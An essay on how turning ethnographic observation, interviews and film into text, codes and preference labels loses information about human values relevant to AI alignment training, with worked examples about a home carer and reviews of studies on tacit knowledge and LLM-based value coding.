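# Turning non-textual evidence of human values into AI training data: what codification loses and whether it can be avoided

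## What codification is and how to measure what it loses

Codification means turning a record or an experience into words, labels or scores that a training process can read. Developers who want an AI system to act in line with human values depend on it, because most training methods can use little else. Yet people show much of what they value through conduct, tone and timing, and seldom write it down. Researchers have therefore proposed ethnography (the close observation of people in their own surroundings), interviews and video as better sources. But this material usually becomes text before a model learns from it, and the text may lack what the researchers set out to collect.

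Suppose a researcher films a home carer's morning visit to an old man who needs help with dressing. The carer has a key, but she knocks and waits. When the man's fingers slip on a shirt button, she keeps her hands in her lap and looks out of the window, and she helps only once he turns to her. The researcher later watches the film and writes a page of notes that includes the sentence "She was patient and let him do his own buttons." A colleague, working through the notes from forty visits, files that sentence under "autonomy". An engineer uses the list of categories to write instructions for raters, who read pairs of chatbot answers and pick the one in each pair that shows more respect for autonomy. A training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model produces more answers like the ones they picked.

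The film is the record, here meaning the trace of an event before anyone has described it. An audio recording or a log of actions would also count. Everything after the film is codification. The researcher's notes are also a re-textualization, which is codification that produces text from material someone collected because text was inadequate. The colleague is coding, which in qualitative research means assigning passages or clips to named categories. The raters' choices are the training signal, meaning whatever changes a model's weights. By the time the visit reaches the model, it has been reduced to the word "autonomy" in a set of instructions, and the raters who apply that word have never seen the man or the shirt.

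The visit could have supplied several forms of training signal. The notes could serve as text to predict, since a language model's basic training consists of predicting how a passage continues. Someone could give the film a label ("respectful") or a score (four out of five). A comparison records which of two things a person prefers. A demonstration is an example of behaviour for the model to imitate, such as a written reply or the recorded movements of the carer's hands. In a relational judgement, people choose among items without having to explain their choice in words, for instance by picking the odd one out of three clips. A two-way label or a single comparison conveys at most one bit, the information in one fair coin toss, whereas a page of notes has room for thousands of bits but contains only what its writer chose, or managed, to write down.

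Comparisons are common in alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024 and found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. Typically, a model produced two responses to a prompt, and a human rater or another model chose between them. They also found that 79% of the papers included no definition or description of values. The sample was drawn from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them on learning from human feedback, so it probably leans towards preference methods. The reviewers classed 66% of the papers as "thin" in their treatment of values and only 3% as "thick", a term from anthropology for description that includes an act's social context. Annotators agreed on this classification only about 53% of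 the time, so those two figures are rough.

### Why text leaves things out

Something can be missing from text because it is too obvious to say, hard to say, or impossible to say without changing it.

Reporting bias is the over-representation in data of what people find worth mentioning, which leaves the obvious unsaid. A carer doesn't write that she refrained from shouting, because everyone expects that of her, however much it matters to the man she cares for. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the common assumption in work on extracting knowledge from text that how often people write about an action or property reflects how often it occurs or how characteristic it is. Their first hypothesis, according to Rudinger's (2017) lecture slides on the paper, is that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to convey it. For example,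 people breathe all day but hardly ever write about it, while newspapers are full of murders, which are rare. These examples concern everyday facts and not values. I infer that the same mechanism should apply to values, since a community's most settled values are also the ones its members most expect of each other.

Other things go unwritten because people struggle to put them into words. The carer can easily report that she knocked, but if someone asks how she knew when to help with the button, she may answer that you get a feel for it. Her account will therefore describe the knocking better than the timing. This is articulability bias, in which data over-represents what people can easily put into words. It needs a different remedy from reporting bias. An interviewer who asks "Did you raise your voice?" gets the missing fact at once, whereas asking the carer about her timing again may produce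 only a longer version of the same answer. A slow replay of the film, or a better vocabulary for pauses, might help her say more.

The look out of the window is harder still. The carer turned away so that the man would not feel watched, and if she had told him why, he would have felt watched. She can tell a researcher later without harming him, but doing so turns her judgement into a rule, such as "Look away when he struggles." Someone could follow that rule with a man who is about to fall, or with one who takes averted eyes for indifference, and so fail at what the carer did well. Adding conditions would improve the rule, but whether any finite number of them would make it equivalent to her judgement is the old question of tacit knowledge.

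### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a face they know among a million others but usually cannot tell how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* notes that the slogan doesn't specify in what sense telling is impossible. It might mean that a person cannot tell everything they know at one time, though each part could be put into words on some occasion, or that some parts can never be put into words.

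Polanyi's own view was more radical than the slogan. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, explains it through the difference between focal and subsidiary awareness. A carpenter driving a nail focuses on the nail and is aware of the hammer only in the background, as a guide for his hand. In Polanyi's account, all knowing combines something in focus with something in the background, so every piece of knowledge has both a tacit and an explicit aspect. Polanyi illustrated how this applies to texts with a traveller who writes to a friend about his journey. The traveller uses his own knowledge to make sense of what he saw, writing and reading letters takes further knowledge, and the friend interprets the letter using what he himself knows. On this view, the sentence about the buttons conveys the carer's patience only by prompting readers to draw on what they already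 know about patience with an old man, so it conveys much less to readers who lack that knowledge.

In the 1970s Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new design that American laboratories had already made to work. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had learned something crucial through personal contact. One crucial detail was the length of a lead at the top of the device. At first, scientists did not necessarily know that the lead's inductance mattered, but they made the lead short enough to work because they were copying working designs.

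Collins later separated three kinds of tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of making them explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", he writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. People keep secrets, or the person who knows does not realize what the listener needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human can ride by it, but a robot with faster reactions might, and Collins thinks this possibility makes the skill less tacit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Collins holds that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allows that a future science of the social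 might prove him wrong.

The three kinds mostly occur together in one activity. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable is collective. The carer's visit divides in a similar way. She never shouts, which is relational knowledge that one question would bring out. The length of her pause is at least partly somatic, since she could not state it, though anyone could time it from the film. Whether an eight-second pause counts as respect or neglect is a collective judgement, because it depends on what the man and the people around him take respect to be, which timing the pause cannot show.

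*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins's scheme slides from classifying knowledge to classifying tasks. A skilled typist's knowledge of the keyboard is no less tacit because an engineer has built a typing machine, and a sieve can sort stones without knowing anything about them. The same objection applies to the lasers. If nobody knew that the length of the lead mattered, then the short lead was a product of copying and not anyone's knowledge. The objection seems right about knowledge, but Collins's focus on tasks is still useful to anyone collecting training data, because a record can contain regularities that no participant could report, including some that no participant knows. A learner that copied the carer's pauses from film might pick up the equivalent of the short lead, but that would not show that it had acquired her sense of when a pause turns into neglect.

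### Uncodifiable, or not yet worth codifying?

Economists have also studied codification, by asking what it costs to write knowledge down. *Knowledge and the Evolving Economy* (Mina, 2010) quotes David and Foray's 1995 definition of codification as the "reduction and conversion of knowledge into messages" that others can process as information. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides the work into building a model, creating a language and writing messages, and argues that new technology was generally lowering the cost. In the example of the visit, the model is the idea that a dressing routine has moments at which a carer can step in or hold back, the language is the list of categories, and the messages are the notes with categories attached. Software that automatically describes film greatly reduces the cost of writing messages, but it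 helps less with the model and the language, which somebody has to work out before a description can mention the right things.

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offer a "skeptical economist's guide" that criticizes loose talk of tacit knowledge. In Kimble's summary, they divide knowledge into what is already articulated, what is unarticulated but could be articulated, and what cannot be articulated, which they set aside as "not very interesting". They focus on the second kind and on the codebook, an authorized dictionary that people use to decode messages. Sometimes no codebook exists, but sometimes a group has absorbed one so thoroughly that nobody consults it, and an observer mistakes codified knowledge for tacit knowledge. For example, the carer may have read "encourage independence in dressing" in a manual twenty years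 ago and forgotten the manual. For Cowan, David and Foray, whether to codify the rest depends on perceived costs and benefits. Applied to values, this account is optimistic because it implies that most of what the notes lack could be written down if someone found it worth doing.

In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) made three objections to Cowan, David and Foray. First, Cowan, David and Foray had conflated know-what, which is knowledge about the world, with know-how, which is skill. Second, they had treated knowledge as either codifiable or not, although it is rare to codify a body of knowledge completely without losing some of its original characteristics. Third, they had assumed that codification is always progress. The second objection bears most directly on training data. On this view, someone can write down the carer's skill,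 but the written version will lack some of its properties.

Kimble also warns that once an organization has codified its work, whatever was left out is likely to disappear from view. Xerox's early attempts at knowledge management captured how the company thought its employees should work and ignored what they did in practice, which later proved vital. Kimble adds that a codebook is expensive to write when people disagree about its content and expensive to keep current when meanings keep shifting. People disagree about values, and values shift, so on the economists' own terms they are among the more expensive things to codify.

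The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Cowan, David and Foray grant that some knowledge cannot be articulated, and their critics grant that people can codify a great deal. They disagree about how much codification loses and whether the loss matters for the purpose at hand. Neither side gives a way to measure this, but one is available for training data.

### The surplus

The surplus is the information about a judgement that is in the record but not in its text version. Written out:

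surplus = I(record; judgement) − I(text; judgement)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Billa (2026) devised the formula for speech in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. In that setting the text is a transcript, and the likely loss is paralinguistic information, meaning what speech conveys by tone, pace, pauses and voice quality rather than by words. The judgements in that paper are labels such as the topic of a news item, the emotion in a line of dialogue, or whether a speaker is being sarcastic. None of these is a value, but the formula works for any judgement one can state, including a verdict on a carer's conduct.

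The size of the surplus depends on the judgement being made. A line of notes may be as good as the film for judging whether the carer arrived on time, in which case the surplus is zero. Billa calls such a task "text-sufficient". But the same notes may be much worse than the film for judging whether she treated the man with respect.

Suppose each visit in a large set is judged either respectful or not, and the two verdicts are equally likely. An observer who has seen neither the film nor the notes has one bit of uncertainty about the verdict. Suppose also that the best possible predictions match the verdict 90% of the time from the film and 70% of the time from the notes, with errors equally common in both directions and no film or page clearer than another. The uncertainty left after seeing the film is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the film provides 0.53 bits of information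 about the verdict. The same calculation for the notes leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so they provide 0.12. The film's surplus over the notes is therefore 0.41 bits. If coding the notes into categories then lowers the best accuracy to 65%, the categories provide only 0.07 bits.

| Material | Best possible accuracy | Information about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Film (the record) | 90% | 0.53 bits |
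| Notes written from the film | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Categories assigned to the notes | 65% | 0.07 bits |

The figure for the film is below 100% partly because people do not judge consistently. If the same panel watched the same visit twice and sometimes reversed its verdicts, no predictor could match them every time. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given this inconsistency. It makes more sense to compare the score for the notes with that ceiling than with 100%.

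The figures in the table cannot rise from one row to the next because of the data processing inequality. If someone produces B from A alone, B cannot contain more information about anything else than A did. Summarizing, translating or sorting the material, or feeding it to a large model, can make the information easier to use but cannot add to it. A photocopy of a blurred photograph may have better contrast, but a number plate that was illegible in the original stays illegible.

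So no learner that sees only the notes can beat 70% on these visits, because that is the most any computation on the notes can achieve. A larger model, or ten times as many pages of the same kind, will bring a poor learner closer to 70% but not past it. The same limit applies to a cascade, which transcribes speech and then gives only the transcript to a language model.

The inequality holds when the notes derive from the film alone. A researcher who was in the room may have smelled gas, or may remember last week's visit, so her notes can contain information that the film lacks. In an extreme case, the surplus would be negative. The surplus is also harder to measure than the example suggests, because we can observe only how well a particular reader or model does, not the best possible accuracy. As Billa points out, whether a text suffices depends on the model as well as the task. If a better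 reader would have reached 80% from the same notes, a surplus computed from 70% overstates the loss.

The same accuracy can also correspond to different amounts of information. Suppose that 40% of the pages settled the verdict and the other 60% were useless. A reader would be right on all of the decisive pages and half of the rest, so the ceiling on accuracy would still be 70%, but the average page would carry 0.4 bits instead of 0.12. A developer who could identify the useless pages would then know which films to watch again.

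### When frequency passes for importance

The surplus describes what is missing from the text of a single case. Reporting bias and articulability bias also distort a collection of texts, because some considerations are mentioned more or less often than their importance warrants. For example, preventing falls and not hurrying people might matter equally to good care, but carers might mention falls in 60% of their written accounts and hurrying in only 5%, because they have to fill in a form after a fall and have nothing to report after an unhurried morning. A learner that treats frequency as importance would then give preventing falls 12 times the weight of not hurrying people.

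Collecting more accounts of the same kind does not correct the error. A hundred accounts yield about 60 mentions of falls and 5 of hurrying, and ten thousand yield about 6,000 and 500. Chance could easily change the 5 to 3 or 7, which would shift the ratio considerably, but in the larger sample the ratio stays close to 12. The additional data therefore makes the learner more certain of a wrong answer.

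Anyone who knows the rates of mention can correct the counts by dividing by them: 6,000 / 0.60 and 500 / 0.05 both equal 10,000, which restores the equality. But the accounts don't contain those rates. To learn how often carers leave hurrying unmentioned when it mattered, someone has to look at the visits themselves.

The example proves only so much, because a learner need not treat how often a consideration appears in text as a measure of its importance. Text also implies things that people rarely state. Few people have written that a house is bigger than its owner, but sentences about people entering houses imply it. Similarly, a complaint that a carer "was in and out in ten minutes" implies a value that carers themselves hardly ever state. How far such inference can correct for the underrepresentation of some values is an empirical question, and the answer will depend on whether the unstated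 values leave traces in what people write.

Film seems to offer a way around both problems, since a camera records conduct that people wouldn't think to mention or couldn't put into words. Whether it does in practice depends on two questions. The first is whether non-textual material inherits the bias when someone codifies it. Someone taking notes from a film may omit the same obvious things as a carer writing from memory, and researchers have measured such omissions in captions. If film-derived text mentions things at rates similar to those in ordinary accounts, filming has done little to reduce the bias. The second is whether developers can avoid codification altogether by end-to-end training, which means training one model from raw input to output with no hand-made text stage in between. Such a model could in principle draw on all 0.53 bits in the film, but only if it uses what the transcript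 or notes would have left out and its training indicates which of the filmed conduct was good.

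## How field notes and interview transcripts put conduct into words

Ethnographers often work without a camera. Suppose one takes notes in the old man's bedroom while the carer helps him dress, and later makes an audio recording of an interview with the carer. Only the notes and the interview transcript would be used for training, and each step in producing them leaves something out.

### From the visit to the notes

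Selection begins before the observer writes anything. From a chair by the door she can see the carer's face but only the man's back, and she cannot watch his fingers and the carer's eyes at once. Her purpose also affects what she notices. If she is studying falls, she may be looking at the rug when the carer turns to the window.

*Writing Ethnographic Fieldnotes* (1995), a handbook by Emerson, Fretz and Shaw, describes how an observer makes jottings during the visit or soon after it. These are words and phrases that will help her recall the scene, such as "has key, knocks. 2nd button. hands in lap, window. he turns." Writing takes her attention away from the room, and a man who sees a stranger write each time he fumbles may try to hide his fumbling. Observers therefore often wait until they are alone to write. By then, the observer has probably forgotten how many seconds the pause lasted.

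She then expands the jottings into full notes, preferably the same day, before her memory fades. Because she also draws on memory, the full notes can contain more about the visit than the jottings do. She may also misremember the scene and write that the man asked for help when he only turned his head.

The handbook advises observers to describe what people did and said in concrete detail and to avoid general verdicts. By that standard, "She was patient and let him do his own buttons" is a poor note, because it gives a verdict and leaves out most of the conduct. A better note would be: "His fingers slipped off the second button twice. She put her hands in her lap and looked out of the window. When he turned towards her, she leaned over and did it up." Readers of this note can judge for themselves whether the carer was patient.

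Those 33 words cover perhaps 15 seconds. At the same density, a half-hour visit would take about 4,000 words and forty visits about 160,000, so the observer will write out a few moments in full and give the rest a line or two. She is likely to choose moments that struck her as unusual, which can introduce reporting bias even if every sentence in her notes is concrete and accurate. Emerson, Fretz and Shaw do not think better technique would produce one correct description. They compare notes that student observers took on supermarket checkout lines. The notes differ in viewpoint and in what the writers thought was happening.

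### Transcription and translation

An audio recorder preserves timing that an observer forgets, but it misses a glance out of the window. Someone then has to transcribe the recording. In *Transcription as Theory* (1979), Elinor Ochs, a linguistic anthropologist who studied young children's talk, argued that a transcript reflects the transcriber's theory of what matters. Transcribers have to select because a transcript that included everything would be unreadable. Ochs wanted them to select knowingly.

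She showed that even a transcript's layout affects how people interpret it. When speech runs down the page like a play script, readers take each line as a response to the line above. That is often wrong for small children, who may carry on with their own topic whatever the adult has just said. If the transcriber gives each speaker a column, readers of English start on the left and tend to see the left-hand speaker as leading the conversation.

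Here is an invented exchange from the dressing routine in two versions. In the detailed version, a number in brackets gives the length of a silence in seconds, and a hyphen marks a word the speaker breaks off.

| Speaker | Plain transcript | Detailed transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Carer | Do you want a hand with that? | Do you want a hand with that? (quietly, facing the window) |
| Man | No, I'm all right. | (2.5) No. (1.0) I'm all ri- (lets go of the button, turns to her) |
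| Carer | Okay. | (0.5) Okay. (does up the button) |

The plain version shows an offer, a refusal and a carer who accepts the refusal. A rater who learned from the field notes that the carer did the button up would conclude that she had ignored what the man said. In the detailed version, the man abandons his refusal halfway through, and the carer notices. The same words support opposite verdicts on whether she respected him, so the surplus here is large.

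The detailed version is selective too. It puts the 2.5-second silence in the man's row, which presents it as his hesitation, although the carer was also choosing to wait. The word "quietly" could describe anything from a murmur to a tactful half-voice. Transcribing at this level of detail is slow, and researchers usually reserve it for short extracts they have already judged interesting.

Translation removes further distinctions. If the two were speaking German, the carer would have to choose between the formal *Sie* and the familiar *du*, and with an elderly client the choice could show respect or a lack of it. An English translation would render both as "you". The translator can add a note about the form of address, but only if she realizes that a later reader will need it.

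### When the observer does the articulating

An observer, like the carer, records only what she finds worth mentioning and has words for. But her field notes need not have the same gaps as the carer's own account, because the observer puts the conduct into words and the carer doesn't have to. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called this way of putting conduct into words thick description and made it the purpose of ethnography.

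In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) retells an example that Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A rapid contraction of the eyelid may be a twitch, a wink, or a parody of someone else's wink. A thin description reports only the contraction, which is the same in all three cases. A thick description identifies which of the three it was, so the writer has to know what the people present intended and what their conventions are. An observer can write, "He winked to let his friend in on the joke," even though no participant would have said so.

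Geertz's best-known case is the Balinese cockfight. As Schmer-Galunder explains, two owners would bet equal sums even when one bird was plainly weaker, and a man might stake much of a year's income on the fight. This looks irrational in a record of the bets alone. Geertz interpreted the betting as a matter of social allegiance and saving face, which the sums do not show.

These cases refute the strong claim that text cannot record what people leave unsaid. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) go further and blame standardized numbers, such as a hospital's readmission rate, for lost meaning. They see words as the format that can keep context, and argue that large language models could at least partly automate the writing and processing of thick descriptions. If they are right, re-textualization does little harm as long as the text is thick enough.

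I think this is too hopeful about automation. Schmer-Galunder says fieldwork usually lasts one to three years, and an observer who spends that long with people learns things about them that are not in any single recording. A language model given one transcript has to fill in the missing context from its general training. That training may include the fact that many old people dislike being watched while they struggle, but the words "No, I'm all right" don't show whether this man was struggling.

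How much an observer corrects reporting bias also depends on her distance from the people she studies. Kommers and colleagues cite Malinowski's account of the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous seas in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Malinowski, an outsider, found the practice remarkable and described it at length. The observer in the old man's bedroom probably shares the carer's assumption that one doesn't shout at clients, so she too will leave out that the carer didn't shout. An outsider notices more of what insiders take for granted but understands less of it at first, which is why thick description takes years.

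### What the observer adds

Geertz admitted that ethnographers' data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions", and critics asked whose constructions prevail. In *Hermes' Dilemma* (1986), Vincent Crapanzano objected that Geertz's essay on the Balinese cockfight attributes thoughts and feelings to "the Balinese" and lets hardly any individual Balinese person speak. Schmer-Galunder similarly argues that early anthropologists developed many of their influential concepts in the service of colonial administration and imposed categories on communities that had no part in making them.

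An observer's vocabulary can distort her notes, just as carers' reporting habits distort their accounts. In the earlier example, carers mentioned falls in 60% of their accounts and hurrying in 5%, although the two mattered equally. Suppose that an observer interested in dignity mentions falls in 20% of her notes and hurrying in 50%. A learner that went by frequency would then make the opposite error, giving hurrying 2.5 times the weight of falls. Pooling 100 carers' accounts with 100 of the observer's notes gives 80 mentions of falls and 55 of hurrying, which is closer to equal only because the two errors point in opposite directions. Pooling notes from two observers with the same training would not offset their errors in this way.

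Researchers can guard against some misreadings by asking the carer and the man to read and correct the notes. The participants then help put their own conduct into words, and they may approve a flattering account or fail to recognize one of their own habits.

Geertz's argument offers much less support for interview transcripts, because in an interview the participant has to find the words. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, argue that people's reasoning about values is largely implicit and that people need systematic guidance, such as structured self-reflection, to become aware of it. They add that system designers without training in such methods may misread what interviewees tell them. They also argue that what a value means in practice takes shape in response to a particular situation. A carer's answer to an interview question about respect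 may therefore not show what the carer will do in a later situation.

### Two disputes in design research

Designers argued about these problems before anyone proposed ethnography as a source of training data. In *Implications for Design* (2006), Paul Dourish criticized the common expectation in human-computer interaction research that an ethnographic paper should end with a list of recommendations for designers. He thought this treated ethnography as a way to gather requirements and discarded its analysis. An ethnographer might show that a dressing routine is partly a negotiation over who is in charge of the man's body. That finding could change a designer's idea of what a care product is for, but a list would reduce it to something like "Allow extra time for buttons."

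Dourish objects to the last step, reducing a finished ethnography to a list, so the full text might still serve designers well if they read it. William Gaver and colleagues had already made a broader objection. In the 1990s Gaver and others developed cultural probes, packets of postcards, maps and disposable cameras that they gave to older people in three European communities. The returns were fragmentary and often odd, and the designers used them as inspiration. Other researchers took up the method but asked questions with clear answers and summarized the results. In *Cultural Probes and the Value of Uncertainty* (2004), Gaver and colleagues replied that this defeated the purpose. They wanted designers to work from the individual returns and accept not knowing exactly what they meant, because a summary removes the strangeness that makes a designer imagine a particular person.

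Their objection suits a small design team that can spend a week with a box of postcards and then test its ideas on people. A training process has no equivalent of being inspired, and a developer needs a way to find out when a model has learned the wrong thing from the material. Gaver and colleagues also did not claim that a summary is a worse basis for predicting what someone will say or do, which is a separate question that experiments can test.

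### How much a summary loses

The largest test so far is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer, which followed a script from the American Voices Project, a sociological study of American life. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances), a personality inventory, and economic games for real money. The researchers put each participant's transcript into the prompt of GPT-4o, a language model, and had it answer the questions as that person. This did not change the model's weights. The outcomes were survey answers, personality scores and game choices, which are stand-ins for values.

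The simulations matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, and participants gave the same answer two weeks later 81.25% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* lists the ratio of these figures, 85%, among its key takeaways. That number needs some care because self-agreement is not a true upper limit on prediction accuracy. Someone who gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will agree with herself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a predictor that always guesses her usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

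Park and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn the interview transcripts into bullet-pointed summaries, with entries such as "Only child" for siblings, to separate the facts from the way people expressed them. The summaries scored 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the full interviews and 0.79 for transcripts with 80% of their content removed at random. The 0.83 and 0.79 come from exploratory comparisons on a sample of 100 participants, whereas the 0.85 comes from all 1,052.

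A 2026 revision of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, makes a cleaner comparison. The team rebuilt the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, and ran the shortened and summarized versions for every participant.

| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores |
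|---|---|---|
| Full interview transcript | 69.4% | 0.83 |
| Bullet-pointed summary | 68.7% | 0.82 |
| Transcript with 80% removed | 67.1% | 0.80 |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 |

Using the summary instead of the full transcript lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points (before rounding) and kept 91% of the transcript's lead over demographic details. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographic details added only about one point to that baseline and the full transcript about ten. For predicting survey answers, a list of facts and stated views keeps most of the useful content of a two-hour interview.

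The revision also weakened the first version's case for interviews. In 2024, simulations built from interviews did better than those built from participants' questionnaire answers. In the revision the two were level, at 69.4% and 69.3%. The earlier questionnaire condition had withheld all answers in the same category as the question being asked, while the later one withheld only the answers to the questions the model was asked. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys may predict attitudes well because the outcome is itself a survey. A multiple-choice form is about as codified as self-description can get, so the tie shows that the extra detail in an interview does little to improve predictions of survey answers.

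The study provides almost no evidence about manner. Speech-recognition software had transcribed the interviews before any simulation began, and the simulations never received the audio. Both the full transcript and the summary therefore lacked the participant's tone and pacing, and the summary also removed the participant's phrasing. Because the experiment compared one text with another, it did not measure how much of the surplus was lost between the recording and its transcript. Even the recording would have missed some of the timing, because the interview software stopped recording a participant's turn after more than four seconds of silence, so the carer's eight-second pause would have ended her turn.

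Text may also be nearly sufficient for predicting survey answers, since a person's tone of voice adds little to a prediction of whether she has a supervisor at work. The games were closer to real conduct, and the interviews did not improve predictions of how participants played. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the full interview, 0.27 with demographic details, and 0.28 when the average choice was predicted for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without capturing how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

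The interviews also contained little about moral attitudes. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 check, for 200 participants, whether the participant had stated or implied the answer to each survey question in the interview. It found a basis for answering 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, and it judged that participants had stated the answer outright for just 1% of the attitude questions. Part of the reason is that the script allotted more than ten minutes to the participant's life story and 80 seconds to "What do you value the most in your life?"

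In one follow-up experiment, the team did change a model's weights, by fine-tuning (further training) the open model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the survey questions. The model matched 75.2% of answers when it also had each person's interview and questionnaire, and 62.2% when it had only demographic details. Text about a person can therefore be useful in training, at least when the model is trained to predict another set of answers on a form.

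*Identity from the Outside* (2026) is one of the few later papers to say what such results cover. It calls the 2024 study the strongest available evidence of how closely a simulation can match a particular person, but classes it as evidence about recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Nobody in that study asked participants' friends or relatives to talk with a simulation and judge whether it behaved like the person they knew. Friends and relatives would notice whether it paused in the right places, so such an experiment could compare simulations built from transcripts with simulations built from the audio.

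## How coding and synthesis reduce interviews to a few values

Interview studies quickly produce more text than anyone can compare by reading. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 interviews about diabetes care at American community health centres, about 1.3 million words in total. Researchers code such transcripts to compare what different people said. A developer who wants training labels, or categories for raters to apply, would start from those codes.

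Coding begins with a codebook, which lists the categories, defines each one and usually gives examples. Researchers either build the list from the transcripts or, in deductive coding, take it from an existing theory. A codebook for the care study might define "autonomy" as "the carer lets the client act at his own pace, or regrets not doing so". The coders practise on a few transcripts together and then work through the rest alone. One coder might file the carer's remark "I don't rush him. My mum hated being rushed" under "autonomy" and another under "family experience". The team calculates how often its coders agreed and settles the differences by discussion or majority vote. It then groups related codes into themes, such as "dignity in routine tasks", and writes a summary of each theme. By then the carer's remark may be one of 23 mentions of dignity, with no reference to her mother.

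Coders agree on some passages by luck, so researchers measure agreement with statistics that correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it equals 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 and regarded 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions.

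### Three values out of ten

Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, applied this procedure to values themselves, whereas most experiments on codification use stand-ins for values. They used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, their anxieties and the social issues their families faced. The interviews were transcribed and translated into English, and six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently marked the most prominent values in each. The experts chose from 58 values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who groups them into ten broad types such as security, tradition and benevolence. The researchers converted the experts' choices into these types and kept three per interviewee by majority vote.

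The experts' alpha was 0.389, so they disagreed about 61% as much as they would have by chance. Kostina and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task, since people express values indirectly and the values overlap.

There are 120 ways to choose three types out of ten, so the result carries at most 6.9 bits per person (log₂ 120). In a study of 121 people, at least two would have the same three types. Ranking the three types would raise the limit to 9.5 bits, and choosing three of the original 58 values without ranking them would raise it to 14.9. The actual information about each person is below these limits because the experts disagreed and some types come up more often than others.

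In the care example, the carer who keeps her hands in her lap cares about the old man's welfare, which Schwartz's scheme counts as benevolence. A colleague who can't bear to watch him struggle and immediately does up every button for him also counts as benevolent. The broad types leave out the difference between them, so training a model on that label would not favor either carer's conduct.

### How language models compared with the experts

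Kostina and colleagues gave the English transcripts to four language models and asked each model for the interviewee's most important values. They tried eight combinations of prompt and transcript length, and the table averages the results. When two lists contain three values each, the F1 score is the percentage of values they share. Rank-biased overlap also depends on order and gives the most weight to the top of the list. To score the experts, the researchers compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five.

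| Source | F1 | Rank-biased overlap | Correlation with expert uncertainty | Median spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 | 0.457 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 | 0.328 | 0.147 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 | 0.379 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 24.9 | 17.9 | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 | – | 0.252 |

Qwen3 came within 1.6 points of the experts on F1, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Three types drawn at random would score 30 on average, and always naming the three types that experts assign most often might do considerably better. The sample also has only 36 values, three from each of twelve interviews, so one extra match raises a run's score by 2.8 points, more than the gap between Qwen3 and the experts. On ranking, Qwen3 scored about 15 points below the experts' 52.0.

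The models matched the experts' uncertainty less well than their choices. Kostina and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how much its answers varied when they changed the prompt, then checked whether the answers varied most on the values that divided the experts. Qwen3 had the highest correlation of the four models, at 0.457. Answers from Qwen3 and Llama also varied less than the experts' answers did, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. Someone with only these models' labels would therefore have a poor idea of which labels to doubt.

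All four models assigned Security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts missed, or may have picked up a bias in training. The study can't show which, because it judged the models only against the experts' votes and nobody checked the labels with the interviewees. The interviewers had asked about anxieties, so the models may have taken talk of worries as evidence that a person values safety.

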